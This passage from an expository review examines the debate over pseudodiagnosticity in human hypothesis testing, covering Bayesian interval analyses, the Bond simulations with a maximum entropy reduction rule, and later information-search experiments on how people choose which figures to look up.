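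Kleiter accepts that intervals are hard to base decisions on, and proposes choosing the value most likely to fall inside the interval when the underlying probabilities are themselves uncertain. This doesn't help much with a long list of symptoms. In Kleiter's simulated example, every value from 0 to 1 is about equally likely to fall inside the interval.

The participants only had to choose a hypothesis, and the 2009 method was designed for that goal. An exact posterior would matter more to a doctor deciding whether a dangerous treatment was worth the risk, since posteriors of .60 and .95 could justify different decisions even though H is the better guess in both cases. If the doctor had observed only D1, the row value would supply that posterior, which would be a good reason to want it.

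### Was this a defence of the original charge?

Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter also suggest that people have evolved mental shortcuts that usually substitute well for Bayesian calculation, but that these shortcuts lead to errors in some tasks. This is much milder than the original verdict and closer to the position of Crupi and colleagues, who allow that participants may simply ask about whichever hypothesis looks more probable. The two sides still disagree about whether that habit fails in this task. Showing that it works well elsewhere would take evidence about the problems people ordinarily face, which the interval formulas don't provide.

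Crupi and Girotto argued in 2014 that Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter had conceded more than they defended. They pointed out that the reply offered a new analysis and didn't try to revive the old interpretation in its original form. If everyone involved now judges that interpretation inadequate, they said, the debate has made some theoretical progress however it ends.

They are right that the argument is new. The original charge was that the column and diagonal values are irrelevant, because the doctor can't revise the prior at all without a complete likelihood ratio. In the 2010 analysis, the anchor alone puts limits on the posterior, and the other values loosen those limits, so they can't be irrelevant if they make the doctor less certain. A narrower form of the original claim still holds, since without assumptions about the hidden figures the doctor needs a complete ratio to calculate an exact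 posterior.

But Crupi and Girotto go too far in suggesting that all parties may have abandoned the original interpretation. In their 2010 paper, Tweney, Doherty and Kleiter say their analysis supports it. They still hold that the row value is diagnostic and the usual choices are not, but for a different reason. Kleiter repeated this verdict in 2018, without mentioning the 2009 paper, and described the usual preference as a confirmation bias.

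Crupi and Girotto's own distinction between misapplying a norm and "data mismatch" helps to identify what remains in dispute. A data mismatch is a faulty translation of the information in a task into formal terms. Starting the interval at .412 when the patient is already known to have both symptoms looks like a mismatch of this kind. It comes from how theorists model the task, and it would arise even if every participant understood the instructions perfectly.

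## What have later simulations and experiments added?

The 2009 analysis was about choosing the right disease, and the 2010 reply was about narrowing down its probability. *Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?* (Bond, Ormerod and Ball, 2013), presented at a workshop on reasoning in London, used a computer simulation to compare the two goals.

### Choosing a disease and estimating its probability

Bond and colleagues varied the prior of H from 10% to 90% and ran through the possible combinations of likelihoods. For each table, they compared the answer based on all four figures with the answer someone would give after seeing only the anchor and one other value, using .50 as the estimate for each hidden figure. They scored each way of searching on how often it led to the right hypothesis and how close it came to the true likelihood ratio for both findings together.

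The best value to look up depended on the goal. For choosing a hypothesis, the column value did better than the row value whenever H was at least as common as not-H, and the row and diagonal values did equally well. The row value was the most likely to give an estimate within 10% of the true ratio.

The result for choosing is what we would expect from the 2009 theorem. The percentages below come from the 2009 assumptions, not from the simulation. They are for a doctor who has observed both symptoms, when the diseases are equally common and the anchor could be any figure from 0 to 1.

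| Figures the doctor sees | Chance of naming the right disease |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Anchor only | 62.5% |
| Anchor and row value, or anchor and diagonal value | 66.7% |
| Anchor and column value | 68.0% |
| Anchor and a value for whichever disease then looks more probable | 68.9% |
| All four | 74.1% |

The column value's advantage over the row value is small here because the average includes low anchors, for which the row value is better. With an anchor of .70, the advantage is nearly four percentage points. Even a doctor who knows the whole table will be wrong about a quarter of the time.

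Looking up the row value leads to better estimates, but they are still usually more than 10% out. A doctor who looks it up still has to guess both figures for D2. If she puts both at .50, they cancel out, and her estimate is good when the real figures are nearly equal. If every table is equally likely, her estimate falls within 10% of the true ratio about 9.5% of the time. If she looks up the column value instead, she has to guess both figures for not-H, and her estimate is that close only about 6.9% of the time.

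Bond and colleagues also proposed their own rule, called maximum entropy reduction (entropy is a measure of uncertainty). For each hypothesis, you multiply its prior by its likelihoods, using .50 for any likelihood you don't know, and then ask about the hypothesis with the larger product. In the doctor's problem, the product is .50 × .70 × .50 = .175 for H and .50 × .50 × .50 = .125 for not-H, so the doctor asks for the column value.

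They illustrate the idea with an extreme version of the pot problem. Explorers have found 900 pots on Coral Island and 100 on Shell Island, and 90% of Coral's pots have curved handles. Up to 810 of Coral's pots could match the one in hand, but no more than 100 of Shell's could. Coral could be in doubt only if fewer than about 12% of its pots have the other feature, so that is the percentage to ask for.

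Despite its name, the rule doesn't require calculating a reduction in entropy. The two products also show which hypothesis is currently more probable, so for two hypotheses the rule amounts to the shortcut that Crupi and colleagues had suggested people might use. It was the best strategy in the simulation for choosing a hypothesis, consistent with the 68.9% in the table. It also had the lowest average error for estimating the ratio, although the row value came within 10% more often. Both results held in larger tables with four findings and three lookups. Bond and colleagues concluded that their rule is the correct standard for both goals.

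That is too strong for estimation, because the ranking depends on how you measure error. With an anchor of .70, the doctor's uncertainty about H is .98 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On the 2009 assumptions, the column value reduces this by .078 bits on average and the row value by .074. But if you measure error by the factor by which the estimated ratio is too high or too low, and count every table equally, the row value does slightly better. The typical error (the geometric mean) is then about 2.7-fold after the row value and 2.9-fold after the column value, whatever the anchor. A doctor who wants to know how probable H is therefore has little reason to prefer either value, even though the column value is worth twice as much as the row value to a doctor who has to name a disease.

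### Do people ask about the more probable hypothesis?

Bond and colleagues put six problems on a public website and used the answers of the first 150 people who completed them all. In some problems participants chose between hypotheses, and in others they estimated how likely each one was. The tables had two hypotheses with two findings, two with four, or three with four. The researchers generated the figures at random. The anchor was always about the first finding, but it appeared under the first hypothesis for some participants and the second for others.

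In the two-by-two tables, people who had to choose a hypothesis spread their requests unevenly over the three hidden cells (p = .023, meaning that a spread at least this uneven would occur 2.3% of the time if people had no preference). Those who had to estimate showed no clear preference (p = .53). The anchor's position also seemed to matter. Requests were uneven when the anchor was at the top left (p = .024) but not at the top right (p = .51). Bond and colleagues asked whether an effect that largely disappears when the table is mirrored can support such important claims about human reasoning.

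The evidence from later simulations and experiments is thin and includes no direct test of the difference between the two positions. Because the figures were random, the results also combine problems with high and low anchors, so someone who always followed the more probable hypothesis would have asked for the column value in some problems and not in others.

A better test is whether each request matched the rule. In the two-by-two tables, the requests did not match it overall, though they did when the anchor was on the left (p = .033) and not when it was on the right (p = .73). This counts against the idea that people handle the standard task by asking about whichever hypothesis looks more probable. It doesn't affect the 2009 theorem, which is about what people should ask for.

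The rule predicted requests much better in the largest tables, where the fit was strong for the first four requests and disappeared on the fifth. Bond and colleagues suggest that larger tables may hold people's attention better, or that people running out of requests start to check their assumptions about the other hypotheses. The evidence for the reversal of strategy they describe on the last request is weak. In the example they single out, 17 of 67 requests followed the rule when they expected about 22, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .22).

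In a doctoral thesis, *Relational information theory*, Bond (2018) reported further experiments and argued that people look for relationships between figures as well as for high or low ones. Bond proposed replacing Bayes' theorem with a formula from the mathematics of quantum mechanics, and presented the theorem as a special case that applies only when the findings are conditionally independent. This is a mistake, because Bayes' theorem works for any pair of findings if you know how often they occur together under each hypothesis. Conditional independence is needed only to work that out from the separate percentages for each finding. Those percentages are compatible with many different answers, so no formula can get a single answer from them without some assumption.

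### Choosing figures without seeing any

Tsiourpas and colleagues removed the anchor. They gave 100 students the problem about the sister's car and a list of the four percentages they could ask for. The students picked two without learning any of the figures.

Girotto, Evans and Legrenzi had tried this in 1996 and found that 58% of participants picked both figures from the same row, which seemed to show that the anchor was causing the pseudodiagnostic choices. But 51% had picked the first two items on the list, which happened to form a row, and only 7% had picked the other row. When Tsiourpas and colleagues used the same order with 50 students, only 28% picked a row. When they put the two figures for car X at the top of the list for another 50 students, 44% picked a row.

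Of the 100 students, 36 picked a row, 33 a column and 31 a diagonal pair, while choosing at random would give about a third of each. The order of the list had a much clearer effect, since 80 students included the first item and random choice would give 50. The students knew that the car had both features, so the percentages in the table above apply to them. Someone who always picked a column would identify the right car 68.0% of the time, only slightly more often than the 66.7% for someone who always picked a row or a diagonal pair.

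Anderson and Doherty (2024), in *Pseudodiagnosticity and preference hierarchy in a search-only inference paradigm*, came to a different conclusion. Michael Doherty also co-wrote the original 1979 paper and the 2010 reply. The earlier experiments with low anchors had left it unclear whether the preference for one hypothesis is part of how people search or a reaction to the percentage they have just read. So Anderson and Doherty asked people to select figures without showing them any. Participants still tended to stay with the same hypothesis, both in what they most wanted to know and in their next preference.

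This makes it unlikely that a high anchor is the whole cause. If people have no figures and no other reason to favour a hypothesis, neither one looks more probable, so they can't be staying with the more probable one. They may carry on with the hypothesis they started thinking about. That fits the proposal by Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan that people think about one hypothesis at a time, although they evidently don't need a high percentage to fix their attention on it. It would also help explain why 43% of participants in the 1993 experiment still asked for the column value when the anchor was only .35. This explanation calls for caution, though, because the students who worked on the sister's car without an anchor showed no such preference.

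The cause of the choice doesn't settle whether it is a mistake. Anderson and Doherty use the original row-only standard. On the 2009 assumptions, someone who can't see any figures does slightly better by staying with one hypothesis, provided the item is known to have both features. The habit would be harder to defend if it continued after a low figure had made that hypothesis improbable.

In *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions*, a conference poster about three studies of this kind, Anderson and Doherty (2023) report that individuals were somewhat consistent in preferring one type of information or the other. Some people may therefore look for likelihood ratios fairly reliably, even though most do not.

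### Consequences and relevance

Tsiourpas and colleagues gave another 100 students a decision with consequences. Half were buying a car for themselves. The other half imagined being newly promoted managers at a car company, choosing between two projects, with their jobs at risk if they chose badly. Overall, 66 students picked a row (33 of the 50 in each group), 22 a column and 12 a diagonal pair.

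A buyer wants to know which car is better, and a likelihood ratio only helps to identify which car someone has. Buyers' choices of information therefore don't show that people reason better when something depends on the answer. Of the 66 students who picked a row, 48 compared the cars on mechanical reliability. Tsiourpas and colleagues suggest that they did so because an unreliable car is a costly mistake.

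A small calculation supports their explanation. Suppose a buyer has no idea what any of the four figures will be, and values a full score at 2 for reliability and 1 for mileage. Comparing the cars on reliability improves her purchase by .33 on average, while learning both figures for one car improves it by .27. If she cares equally about the two features, every pair of figures is equally useful. So the students' choices make sense as a way to buy a good car, but they don't show that anyone understood how to test a hypothesis.

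Villejoubert and Vallée-Tourangeau (2012), in *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning*, varied the relevance of the anchor's feature and found that it determined whether participants went on to ask for the row value. Neither main account predicts this directly. For a truth seeker, a feature matters only because of how often it occurs under each hypothesis, so its relevance should make no difference unless it changes what people expect the hidden figures to be. The claim that people can think about only one hypothesis at a time doesn't by itself explain why a feature's relevance would affect which hypothesis they think about.

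Counts of diagonal choices could help separate these explanations, because the diagonal value differs from the row value only in being about a feature whose frequency participants have not just read. With the high anchor in 1993, nearly twice as many people chose the row value as the diagonal value. Among students who had no anchor and wanted to identify the sister's car, the split was almost even, at 36 row pairs to 31 diagonal pairs. This difference suggests that the anchor draws some people's attention to a feature as well as to a hypothesis, although those who chose the row value may have wanted the likelihood ratio. Few other experimenters counted diagonal choices separately, so there is little evidence to check this against.
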